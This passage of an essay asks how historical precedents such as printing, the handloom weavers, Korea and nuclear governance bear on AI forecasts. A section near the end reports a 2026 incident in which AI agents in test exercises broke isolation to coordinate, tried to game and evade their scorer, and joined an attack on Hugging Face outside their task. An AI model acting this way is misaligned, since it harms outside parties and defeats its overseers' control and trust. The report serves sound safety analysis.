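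The first doctor thinks B1 is eight times as likely as A1, so she attributes the A1 result to error. Her confidence that the disease is a B rises from 65 to 82 percent. The second doctor reasons the same way from the opposite expectations, and his confidence that the disease is an A also rises to 82 percent. Both followed the rules of probability exactly. The students who read about the death penalty may have done something similar, although Jern and colleagues claim only that nobody can rule this out.

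The study tested the idea on 417 people recruited online, using made-up disease names so that nobody would have strong feelings about the answer. One group saw charts and test results that should have made them more confident, a second group saw results that should have made them less confident, and a control group saw results that should have made no difference. Among participants who also had to say which test was more likely to be right, 43 percent of the first group became more confident, compared with 22 percent of the control group. In the second group, 63 percent became less confident, compared with 39 percent of the control group.

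The researchers call this "qualified support" for their account, which seems fair. People's background beliefs affected their conclusions in roughly the right way, but many people still reached the wrong conclusion. When participants did not have to choose between the tests, those who should have become more confident most often became less confident.

Scott Plous's experiment on nuclear power, which Jern and colleagues also discuss, is closer to the argument about AI. In 1991 he reported giving supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same description of a real breakdown that the operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became more certain that it is not. This is a double reading of a single near miss. (The earlier experiments on near misses with hurricanes and space missions did not divide people by their opinions in this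 way.)

Both responses could be reasonable. Someone who thinks all machines break down sometimes would expect contained breakdowns even in a safe industry, while someone who thinks a safe industry would have no breakdowns would see any breakdown as a bad sign. They would then disagree about how safe industries behave, which people could study by comparing industries with good and bad safety records. The disagreement would be harder to study if each side simply believed what it wanted to. Plous's result fits either explanation.

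The philosopher Kevin Dorst points out a limit to this defence in *Rational Polarization*. He says the standard rules of probability never allow people to polarize predictably, whatever their background beliefs. Suppose Alice is 70 percent sure that nuclear power is safe, and she knows that the next report she reads will raise this to 80 percent whatever it contains. She should then be 80 percent sure already. If a report of a contained breakdown would reassure her, some other report, such as one of an uncontained breakdown, must be able to worry her. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can still be rational, but he has to reject the standard assumptions to defend it.

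People can use this to check themselves. Someone who finds printing, the Industrial Revolution and eighty years without nuclear war all reassuring may be right about all three. But if they could have predicted that reaction before they knew any of the history, they learned less from it than they think. The same is true of someone who finds all three alarming.

### Roosevelt or Churchill?

People may also read an episode differently because they know different things about it. When an American-led coalition went to war in January 1991 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, many of the war's supporters compared Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, to Hitler. Spellman and Holyoak (1992) used the comparison in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* to study how people match one situation to another. In the first two days of the war, they asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles to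 suppose that Saddam was Hitler, whether or not they agreed, and to name the best match for President Bush and the other countries.

Of the 122 students who tried, many knew too little about the Second World War to answer fully. The main analysis covers 42 who matched Iraq with Germany and gave usable answers for the rest. They disagreed about the American side:

| | United States in 1991 matched with the wartime United States | United States in 1991 matched with Britain |
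|---|---|---|
| Bush matched with Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush matched with Churchill | 6 | 13 |

Bush resembled both of the main answers, Franklin Roosevelt as an American president whose country supplied most of the equipment, and Winston Churchill as a leader of the early opposition to an invader. Students mostly kept a leader and his country together, so changing one match changed the others. Among those who named a match for Saudi Arabia, half of the students who matched the United States with itself chose Britain, while none of those who matched the United States with Britain did.

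In a second experiment, the researchers gave each of 76 students one of four short histories of the Second World War, all true but with different emphases. One described how Churchill inspired the British and led the Allies, and how the United States stayed out until Japan bombed it. Of the students who read it, 11 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain, while 2 matched Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with the wartime United States. Another described how Roosevelt wanted to enter the war and armed the Allies. Of the students who read that one, 11 chose Roosevelt and the wartime United States, and 1 chose Churchill and Britain.

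The other two histories were meant to get students to separate the leader from his country, for instance by praising Churchill personally but stressing America's role as a nation, but they almost never did. Overall, 88 percent of the students who gave clear answers kept the leader and country together. People seem to want a coherent mapping, even when the facts they are given favour a mixture.

Prior views may also shape how a reader applies the history of printing to AI. If he compares ChatGPT to Gutenberg's first press, today's governments are like princes who had decades to adapt, but if he compares it to Luther's pamphlets, they are like rulers who had only a few years. A writer can encourage either comparison without saying anything false.

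However, the experiment does not show that the students' opinions of the war influenced their answers. The first group also filled in a survey about the crisis, but Spellman and Holyoak did not report whether supporters and opponents of the war made different matches. In *Pragmatics in Analogical Mapping* (1996), they ran three experiments on pairs of situations in which some elements had more than one plausible match, and found that people's goals affected which match they preferred. Someone who wants to know how to protect workers may therefore map the Industrial Revolution onto AI differently from someone who wants to know how to raise output, even if both have read the same book.

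### Korea and the decision to fight in Vietnam

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argued in *Analogies at War* (1992) that people do not use history only to defend what they already want to do. If they did, it would not matter much which mapping they chose. Khong studied the American decisions to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965, using declassified documents and interviews with former officials. The officials had talked about earlier wars in private as well as in public, which is some evidence that they were not just looking for material for speeches.

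Khong's main example is the Korean War, which can be read two ways. In 1950 American forces drove back an invasion of South Korea by the communist North, which suggested that the United States could save South Vietnam too. But when the Americans advanced towards the Chinese border, China sent in its army, which suggested that attacking North Vietnam too hard would be dangerous. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson chose to bomb the North and send large numbers of troops to the South, but he refused the much heavier bombing that some of his generals wanted. Khong argues that Korea helps explain both the decision to fight and the decision to hold back.

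This is a strong argument because a wish to stop communism would have justified any of the more aggressive options, so it does not explain why Johnson preferred a limited one. The officials also seem to have taken both the reassuring and the alarming lessons from the same war seriously, instead of picking the one they liked.

Even so, Johnson had other reasons for restraint. He wanted to protect his social reforms at home, and China's closeness to Vietnam would have worried him even if he had never thought about Korea. Officials' use of the Korean precedent in private does not prove they believed in it either, since they also try to persuade one another in meetings. George Ball, the under secretary of state and the best-known opponent of escalation, argued that Vietnam was unlike Korea and pointed to the French defeat there in 1954, as one would expect if people choose the precedent that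 suits their policy.

But Ball could also have opposed escalation because of what had happened to the French. Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, had been responsible for Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when the Korean War began, and that experience partly shaped the opinions he brought to the debate over Vietnam in 1965. In a case like his, it is misleading to ask whether history or prior opinion decided the matter, because earlier history had helped form the opinion.

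### Where experts disagree about AI

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some direct evidence about AI by analysing what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about its risks between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently summarized each guest's views and broke them down into conclusions and premises, and a third compared their work and produced a final version. This version contained 1,943 conclusions, and its premises were sorted into facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values.

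The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for the premises that contradicted each other. They also identified the basic disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences. For the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence and for its effects on jobs, the basic disagreements were of these kinds:

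| Type of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. The speakers often talked about facts, which were more than a third of all the premises in both debates, but seldom disagreed about them. Values mattered more in a third debate, about AI companions and human relationships, but that debate involved far fewer people.

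LeCun argued that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, so they will do the same with AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answered that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. Both could accept that countermeasures had worked in the past, but they disagreed about whether the pattern extends to a disaster that people cannot recover from.

On jobs, optimists relied heavily on the past. Seventeen speakers argued that automating routine tasks moves people into better work, and others said that new jobs have historically made up for lost ones. Some pessimists replied that AI can do the thinking as well, so the pattern will not repeat. Others expected the gains to go to a few people. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, a pair the researchers examined closely, agreed that AI will eliminate jobs but disagreed about whether the gains will spread without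 help from governments, and about whether a change that is good on average is still an emergency if it harms some people.

These results fit the arguments over printing and the Industrial Revolution, where people often agree on the events but disagree about their causes or about whether the pattern will repeat. But the results come from one podcast, whose guests are mostly technologists and academics. The language models also had to infer unstated premises for about three-quarters of the conclusions. Values were the kind of premise speakers most often left unstated. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, but they checked only how the models had extracted the arguments, not how the models had classified the disagreements.

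A list of someone's premises doesn't show whether the premises came before the view they support. LeCun may be calm about AI because he believes that countermeasures always appear, or he may find that pattern convincing because he is already calm. Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do.

### An experiment on a single episode

None of these studies measures how people's opinions of AI affect the lesson they take from the same historical episode. An experiment could do this fairly cheaply.

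The first part would use an invented technology, so that nobody has a prior opinion of it. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would read an optimistic expert forecast about it, and the other half a pessimistic one. Participants would then read the same account of the handloom weavers, including their good years, their ruin and the later growth of factory jobs. They would say what the episode suggests about the new technology and which facts in it matter most. Some people in each half would instead read an unrelated text, to show how much the forecasts alone had affected their expectations. Because the forecasts would be assigned at random, any difference between the halves in which facts they picked out would be an effect of the prior view. In a survey of people's existing opinions, such a difference might instead reflect their politics, education or jobs.

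The second part would use AI and people's real opinions of it, which the researchers would record a few weeks earlier. Half the participants would learn that the questions were about AI before reading about the weavers. The other half would learn this only after writing down what they thought the episode showed about technology. If optimists and pessimists read the story differently only when they knew the questions were about AI, they would probably be fitting the history to their conclusion. If they differed just as much without knowing, the difference would more likely come from their background beliefs about, say, markets or governments.

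Researchers could also ask about those beliefs and check whether they account for the difference. *Rational Irrationality* took a similar approach to climate change, fitting models of rational belief change to experimental data to identify what contributes to polarization. Measuring opinions before and after reading would also be important, because the replications of the death penalty experiment suggest that people are poor judges of how much their own opinions have changed.

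The experiment would need to be much larger than most of those above. If 60 percent of hopeful readers and 50 percent of worried ones took a reassuring lesson from the weavers, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 24 people in each group, as in the 1979 experiment, they would usually miss it.

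## How much can a precedent with two readings tell us about AI?

Even a reader with no opinion of AI must decide how much the history of printing, or of the handloom weavers, should change what they expect from AI. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of inference for decades, mostly with examples from physics and astronomy. Probability theory can be used to estimate roughly how large the change should be, and for sweeping claims about AI it is usually small.

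### What makes an analogy evidence

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), Mary Hesse compared gas molecules with billiard balls. She called their known likenesses, such as moving and colliding, the positive analogy, and their known differences, such as the balls having colours, the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features nobody has checked yet, and predictions are about these. Hesse accepted a prediction only if the known likenesses were causally linked to the predicted feature in the source (here, the billiard balls) and no known difference was essential to that link.

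One difference between the printing press and AI that might be essential is that the press made text cheap to copy, while a language model mainly makes it cheaper to write. Copying has cost almost nothing since the spread of the internet. If the Reformation grew because one professor's words could reach all of Germany within weeks, AI adds little, since anyone with a website could already do that. If it grew because hundreds of lesser writers could answer each new attack with their own pamphlets, AI may add a great deal. The argument from the religious wars to AI therefore depends on which of these drove the Reformation in the 1520s, a question that people who make the argument rarely mention.

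Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on analogy, proposes a similar test in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). An argument by analogy must state the link in the source case explicitly, and there must be some reason to think the same kind of link could hold in the target case. "Printing was followed by war" fails because it states no link. The weavers' story does better because it states each step. Machines took over weaving, employers needed fewer weavers, and weavers had few other trades to enter. Readers can ask whether each step could hold for translators or junior programmers.

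Passing Bartha's test only makes a conclusion plausible enough to take seriously. Both readings of an episode can pass it, because cheap text could plausibly help scientists and agitators at the same time.

John Norton doubts that any general form of argument from analogy is valid. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he describes how Galileo saw through a telescope that the Moon had bright points beyond the edge of its sunlit part, and that these points grew as the Sun rose higher. Galileo concluded that they were mountain tops catching the early light, as on Earth. On Norton's account, this conclusion was justified by the fact that in both places light travels in straight lines and solid objects cast shadows, not by the resemblance between Earth and Moon.

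Norton's view explains why the same form of argument can use the printing press to predict either a scientific revolution or a religious war. The form does not justify either conclusion, so counting resemblances cannot settle whether AI belongs with past inventions or with new human species. Settling that requires a fact about what AI does, but history offers few facts as dependable as the behaviour of light. "People rebel when they can read", for example, has too many exceptions to support an inference by itself. A person arguing from history therefore usually has to settle for plausibility in Bartha's sense, and use the precedent to find out which facts about AI to look for.

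### How far a precedent should move a belief

The likelihood ratio, used earlier to show how little we can learn about low yearly risks from eighty years without nuclear war, also applies to precedents. For a given claim about AI, it is the probability that the past episode would have gone as it did if the claim is true, divided by the probability if the claim is false.

To apply a likelihood ratio, one converts a belief into odds and multiplies them by the ratio. A person who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of doing lasting severe harm gives it odds of 1 to 9. If the religious wars after printing have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for that claim, the odds become 1.2 to 9, or about 12 percent. Someone who starts at 50 percent has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1.2 to 1, or about 55 percent.

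| Belief before | After a ratio of 1.2 | After a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 25% |
| 20% | 23% | 43% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% |

These two people read the same history and reasoned correctly, but their beliefs are now slightly further apart in percentage points than before. Their disagreement came from something other than that history, and a ratio of 1.2 is too weak to remove it.

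What AI does in the 2030s can bear on the probability of a war in 1618 only through a shared cause, such as a general tendency for cheaper text to set off large-scale violence. Suppose a great European war had an 80 percent chance if that tendency is real and a 60 percent chance if it isn't, because the dynasties might have fought anyway. Suppose also that the tendency has an 84 percent chance of being real if AI is going to do severe harm, and a 20 percent chance if it is not. The probability of the war is then 76.8 percent in the first case (84 percent of 80, plus 16 percent of 60) and 64 percent in the second, so the war is 1.2 times as likely in the first case.

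If the tendency has nothing to do with how AI turns out, the two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the wars are no evidence either way. Even if the tendency completely determined whether AI did harm, the ratio could not exceed 80 divided by 60, or about 1.33, because a war that was fairly likely anyway cannot be strong evidence about the technology that came before it.

A precedent can tell us more about a narrower claim. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance that AI will make wages lag behind output for a decade, and thinks Britain's experience was three times as probable if that claim is true than if it is false. Their estimate should rise to about 43 percent, which is a large change from one episode. A ratio of 3 is plausible here because the claim and the episode concern the same thing, and because economists can check the steps by which machines affected wages.

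But it assumes that machines caused the lag, and economists dispute that. Suppose that, if machines were the cause, the British lag had a 60 percent chance of happening if the claim about AI is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. Suppose also that, if war and high bread prices were the cause, the chance was 30 percent either way. A person who finds the two explanations equally likely should average them, which gives 45 percent if the claim is true and 25 percent if it is false, a ratio of 1.8. Their belief in the claim then rises from 20 percent to 31 percent. Research on the causes of an old wage lag can therefore change a forecast about AI, even though it adds no information about AI.

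All these figures are invented, and no one knows the true ones, but using them makes a person commit to something specific. Anyone who raises their estimate that AI is dangerous from 10 percent to 50 percent after reading about the Thirty Years' War is treating the war as nine times as probable if AI is dangerous as if AI is safe. They would probably not defend that number if asked.

The two readings of an episode usually concern different claims, so they don't have to cancel. AI could do lasting, severe harm to some people and also bring enormous gains in medicine, as printing harmed people accused of witchcraft and helped astronomers. A person can accept both readings of printing and raise their forecasts of both the harm and the gains. The readings would cancel if the wars favoured a claim by a factor of 1.2 and the growth of science counted against the same claim by the same factor.

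### Counting the same evidence twice

A long list of precedents might shift someone's view more than a single one does. If each had a ratio of 1.2, it would take about twelve to bring someone from 10 percent to 50 percent confidence in the claim about AI. The precedents would also have to be independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, knowing how one turned out would not help us predict the others.

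Well-known precedents are rarely close to independent. Three independent episodes with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would have a combined ratio of 27, enough to raise a 20 percent belief to 87 percent. But suppose the three are British spinning, British weaving and Belgian spinning. The British trades shared the same wars, laws against unions and growing population, and the Belgian mills started out with machines and mechanics from Britain. If the second and third cases mostly repeat the conditions of the first, the combined ratio stays close to 3 and the belief close to 43 percent. Counting them separately is like reading one eyewitness's story in three newspapers and counting three witnesses.

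Dickinson bases his cycle of wonder, fear and legislation on examples that run from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT and online deepfakes. Several of the later ones come from the same country and legal tradition, so they may reflect American lawmaking more than technology. The last two are also part of the case he wants to predict, and they cannot yet confirm the end of the pattern because it's too early to know what laws about them will do.

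Using different precedents for different questions avoids the double counting. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology for its irreversible, worldwide risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its effects on productivity and work, and to fifty years of computing for its continuity with what came before. This is sensible, but it leaves only one precedent for each question. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) reports that the researchers Zaidi and Dafoe raise the same difficulty about the early atomic age, which is a single case whose surviving record may be biased.

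### What both readings agree on

People who draw opposite lessons from printing or the factories still agree that the technology had very large effects, that nobody foresaw most of them, and that the gains were uneven. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* starts from this common ground and argues that most inventions brought both good and bad results, and that how governments responded was crucial in limiting the harm.

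Both sides chose famous technologies as their cases, which biases their samples in the same way. Their agreement on these points therefore doesn't make the points more reliable.

The bias is worst for large effects. Suppose both enthusiasts and worriers expected 200 inventions to change the world, but only ten did, and the other 190 faded or found a modest use. A writer looking for precedents three centuries later will think of the ten and find that all of them transformed society, though the real rate was 5 percent. Supersonic airliners carried paying passengers only from 1976 to 2003, and hardly anybody cites them as a precedent for AI. The fame of the printing press is therefore no evidence that AI will matter as much. That belief needs other evidence, such as what AI systems can already do.

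Accounts of poor foresight are probably exaggerated too, though by less, because a technology that surprised everyone makes a better story than one that did roughly what its makers promised. But the promises made for the 190 failures were also wrong, so a fair sample might show foresight to be just as bad. The typical error in that sample would be expecting too much rather than too little.

The most reliable lesson from these precedents is that gains are uneven. Looking only at technologies with large effects makes sense here, because people who worry about AI and inequality assume its effects will be large. Almost any change big enough to reorganise an economy will help some people before others and ruin a few. But the famous cases can't provide a reliable figure for how uneven the gains are, because trades that collapsed amid riots left more records than trades that shrank as their members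 retired.

Selection misleads readers more when a writer also picks cases by how they ended. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) criticises a podcast discussion of why people keep fearing new things when the telephone, the bicycle and the novel all turned out well. People love all three, so the old fears about them look silly. In the 1920s, public health scientists warned against adding lead to petrol, and they were right. A list that began with leaded petrol, asbestos and thalidomide would make reassurances about new products look just as foolish.

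*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar list of fears. It calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, and cites predictions from the 1960s and 1970s of famine and unsustainable population. Those predictions did fail badly. But people tend to call a fear that came true a warning rather than a panic, so a list of panics will include only the fears that proved wrong.

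### Does AI transmit or act?

Even if historians agreed completely about what printing did, the comparison would fail if AI were the wrong kind of thing to compare with a printing press, which is seriously disputed.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that talk of large models as intelligent agents is "fundamentally misconceived". They think a large model is a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated. A passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *‘Large A.I. Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies’* compares these models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and one of the paper's four co-authors, explains that ideas always pass between minds through something outside them, such as speech or diagrams. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology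 as one that changes how this happens, as printing and sound recording did, and describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

If that is right, printing is close to an ideal precedent. Harari takes the opposite view. In *Nexus* he argues that a press could not decide what to print, whereas AI can make decisions and produce ideas by itself, which makes it an agent rather than a tool like earlier information technologies.

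An incident in July 2026 bears directly on this question. OpenAI was using cybersecurity exercises to test AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

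Many of the agents had an exercise that was accidentally impossible, because the software flaw they were meant to exploit could not be exploited. They looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and soon found how to produce the answer it would accept. But they believed it would also check the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents spent days trying to defeat it, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined in anyway.

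The agents also organised themselves. One sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to run experiments whose results would help the group.

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to contact one another or attack another company. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes a warning in OpenAI's own report about "dangerous actions that no human directed". A printing press has never done anything like this, so Harari's distinction between a tool and an agent describes a real difference, at least for models that people set to work as agents.

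Farrell and colleagues could still be right about some things. *AI as Social Technology*, in which Farrell and Shalizi restate the argument, calls it a category error to think of large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test that people had given them, not pursuing an aim they had invented, though they used methods those people had tried to prevent. The article also compares AI to bureaucracies, and a thousand agents handing out assignments look much more like a bureaucracy than a printing press. Officials in a large organisation can pursue a target until they defeat its purpose, without anyone at the top having chosen that. Farrell and Shalizi could fairly claim that this supports them, but they would have to replace print as their main precedent with bureaucracy, which has a much less reassuring history.

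The evidence has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over several visits, OpenAI could remove confidential material from what they published, and some of the agents' communication was missing from the data. There was also far too much to read, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to go through the records. The investigators didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident that they would have. These limits matter more for questions about the agents' motives than for the basic facts that the agents communicated and attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI accepts.

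The incident weakens both readings of printing, though not equally. Printing did harm only through human decisions. A prince had to raise an army and a court had to convict a witch, so people could in principle stop the harm by deciding differently, and in the end they mostly did. The argument that society adapted to the press and will adapt to AI relies on this. If AI systems can take harmful steps that nobody decided on, they can do harm in a way that printing could not, and the damage after 1517 is no longer a guide to the worst that could happen.

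The alarming reading is weaker too. It depends on persuasion, because cheap pamphlets moved people to fight, and agents that break into a company's servers are no evidence that AI will do the same. The Hugging Face break-in may be a reason to worry more about AI, but it doesn't support the comparison with Luther's time. The hopeful side can also argue that a technology able to act might do useful work that no book could, such as running experiments, so printing may understate the benefits too. On balance, the reassuring reading suffers more because people use it to set an upper limit on the harm, while few people who cite the religious wars claim that AI could do nothing worse.

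The incident already has two readings. According to TechCentral.ie, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said researchers had essentially triggered it by giving the models roughly 200 impossible tasks, which suggests a testing mistake that careful engineers could avoid. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Compared with the incidents of six months earlier, she wrote, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing how close takeover felt, not estimating its probability, and one incident cannot show how fast the remaining distance will shrink. Still, Bernstein and Cotra are arguing about AI itself, so neither has to show that it resembles a hand press.

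### Whether to use history at all

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts governments from practical rules for particular sectors. The political scientist Julia Morse is more willing to draw on precedents. Oxford Martin School's *Back to the future?* (2025), the announcement of a talk she gave there, notes that people worried about an arms race look to nuclear institutions, while those worried about uncertainty prefer something like the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. Each institution grew out of its own political opportunities and constraints, and Morse thinks many of these don't fit AI well. Her examples also suggest that people choose a precedent to match the problem they already have in mind.

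Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the RAND Corporation, tries to make the choice less arbitrary. It examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption software and genetic engineering, and argues that the right model depends on what AI turns out to be like:

| If AI turns out to be | The closest model |
|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to build, and dependent on equipment that governments can track | Nuclear technology |
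| Low in risk | The internet |
| Very dangerous but cheap and easy to build | Genetic engineering |

In the last case, the American government's attempt to restrict encryption is a warning. Export controls failed to stop the software from spreading, and officials ended up putting national security in conflict with the country's economic interests.

This is close to what Norton would recommend, because facts about AI decide which precedent applies. It also means that the precedents can't settle the main argument, because people who already disagree about whether AI is dangerous will read different rows of the table. Vermeer accepts this, concluding that AI is like all of these examples "and none of them", and repeats a remark by the researcher Matthijs Maas that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

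The same report has a good example of how to learn from a double reading. In the 1970s, biologists worried that altered microbes might cause cancer and called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. Laboratories everywhere observed it. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules under which the work could resume. Supporters of a pause in AI research often cite this success. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from edited embryos. He had gone ahead despite earlier warnings and his own country's rules, and other researchers had known about it and not stopped him. When scientists then called for a new moratorium, many of their leading colleagues refused to support it.

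Together, the two episodes suggest what a pause depends on, while either one alone would support a simple lesson about whether pauses work. In the 1970s the group was small and the worry was about technical safety. By 2018 the field was larger, commercial interests were greater and much of the dispute was ethical. AI has more in common with the later case. An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause on large AI experiments, and Vermeer notes that even many of its signatories ignored it. He adds that a serious incident might change this. OpenAI said it had slowed the pace of some research after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mother Jones. That fits his suggestion, but one company slowing part of its work is a much smaller step than the Asilomar pause.

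Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, makes the strongest case for continuing to use historical comparisons. She thinks critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons are attacking only one use of the analogy, copying a policy. The works she reviewed also draw on it for concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe rivalry over AI and notice where it differs from the nuclear case. They use it to warn against failed approaches and to make radical proposals seem worth discussing.

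The works she reviewed also contain precedents with two readings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it. One study treats the rejection as a warning that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in American dominance. Others find it encouraging that governments seriously considered giving up so much sovereignty, and one group has revived the plan's underlying idea for use with AI.

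Hatz argues that these uses need little similarity between the two technologies, and that for warnings the insight can come from the differences. This seems right about concepts and about widening the range of proposals, since an idea can be worth considering without being probable. RAND also used history to widen the range of proposals at a workshop in Washington in June 2024. RAND (2025) describes combining history with backcasting, which means starting from an imagined future and working out how people might have got there.

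A warning drawn from a precedent, like a recommendation, needs to identify what caused the outcome and show that the same cause applies to AI. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to avoid a similar plan for AI only if whatever caused the failure is still present. If Stalin would have rejected any offer, the plan's terms were not the problem, and today's governments might accept similar ones. Röhrlich makes a related complaint that simple analogies underestimate how complicated global governance is, and gives the example of the belief that there are hard lines between peaceful and military nuclear technology.

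A single precedent can refute a claim that something always or never happens, without a likelihood ratio or a list of similar cases. The handloom weavers of the 1820s are a counterexample to the claim that new machines always leave the workers they compete with better off before long. A generation earlier, handloom weavers prospered on cheap machine-made yarn, which refutes the claim that automation never raises the pay of workers at the next stage of production. Neither refutation depends on weaving being similar to AI, because both claims are about all technologies.
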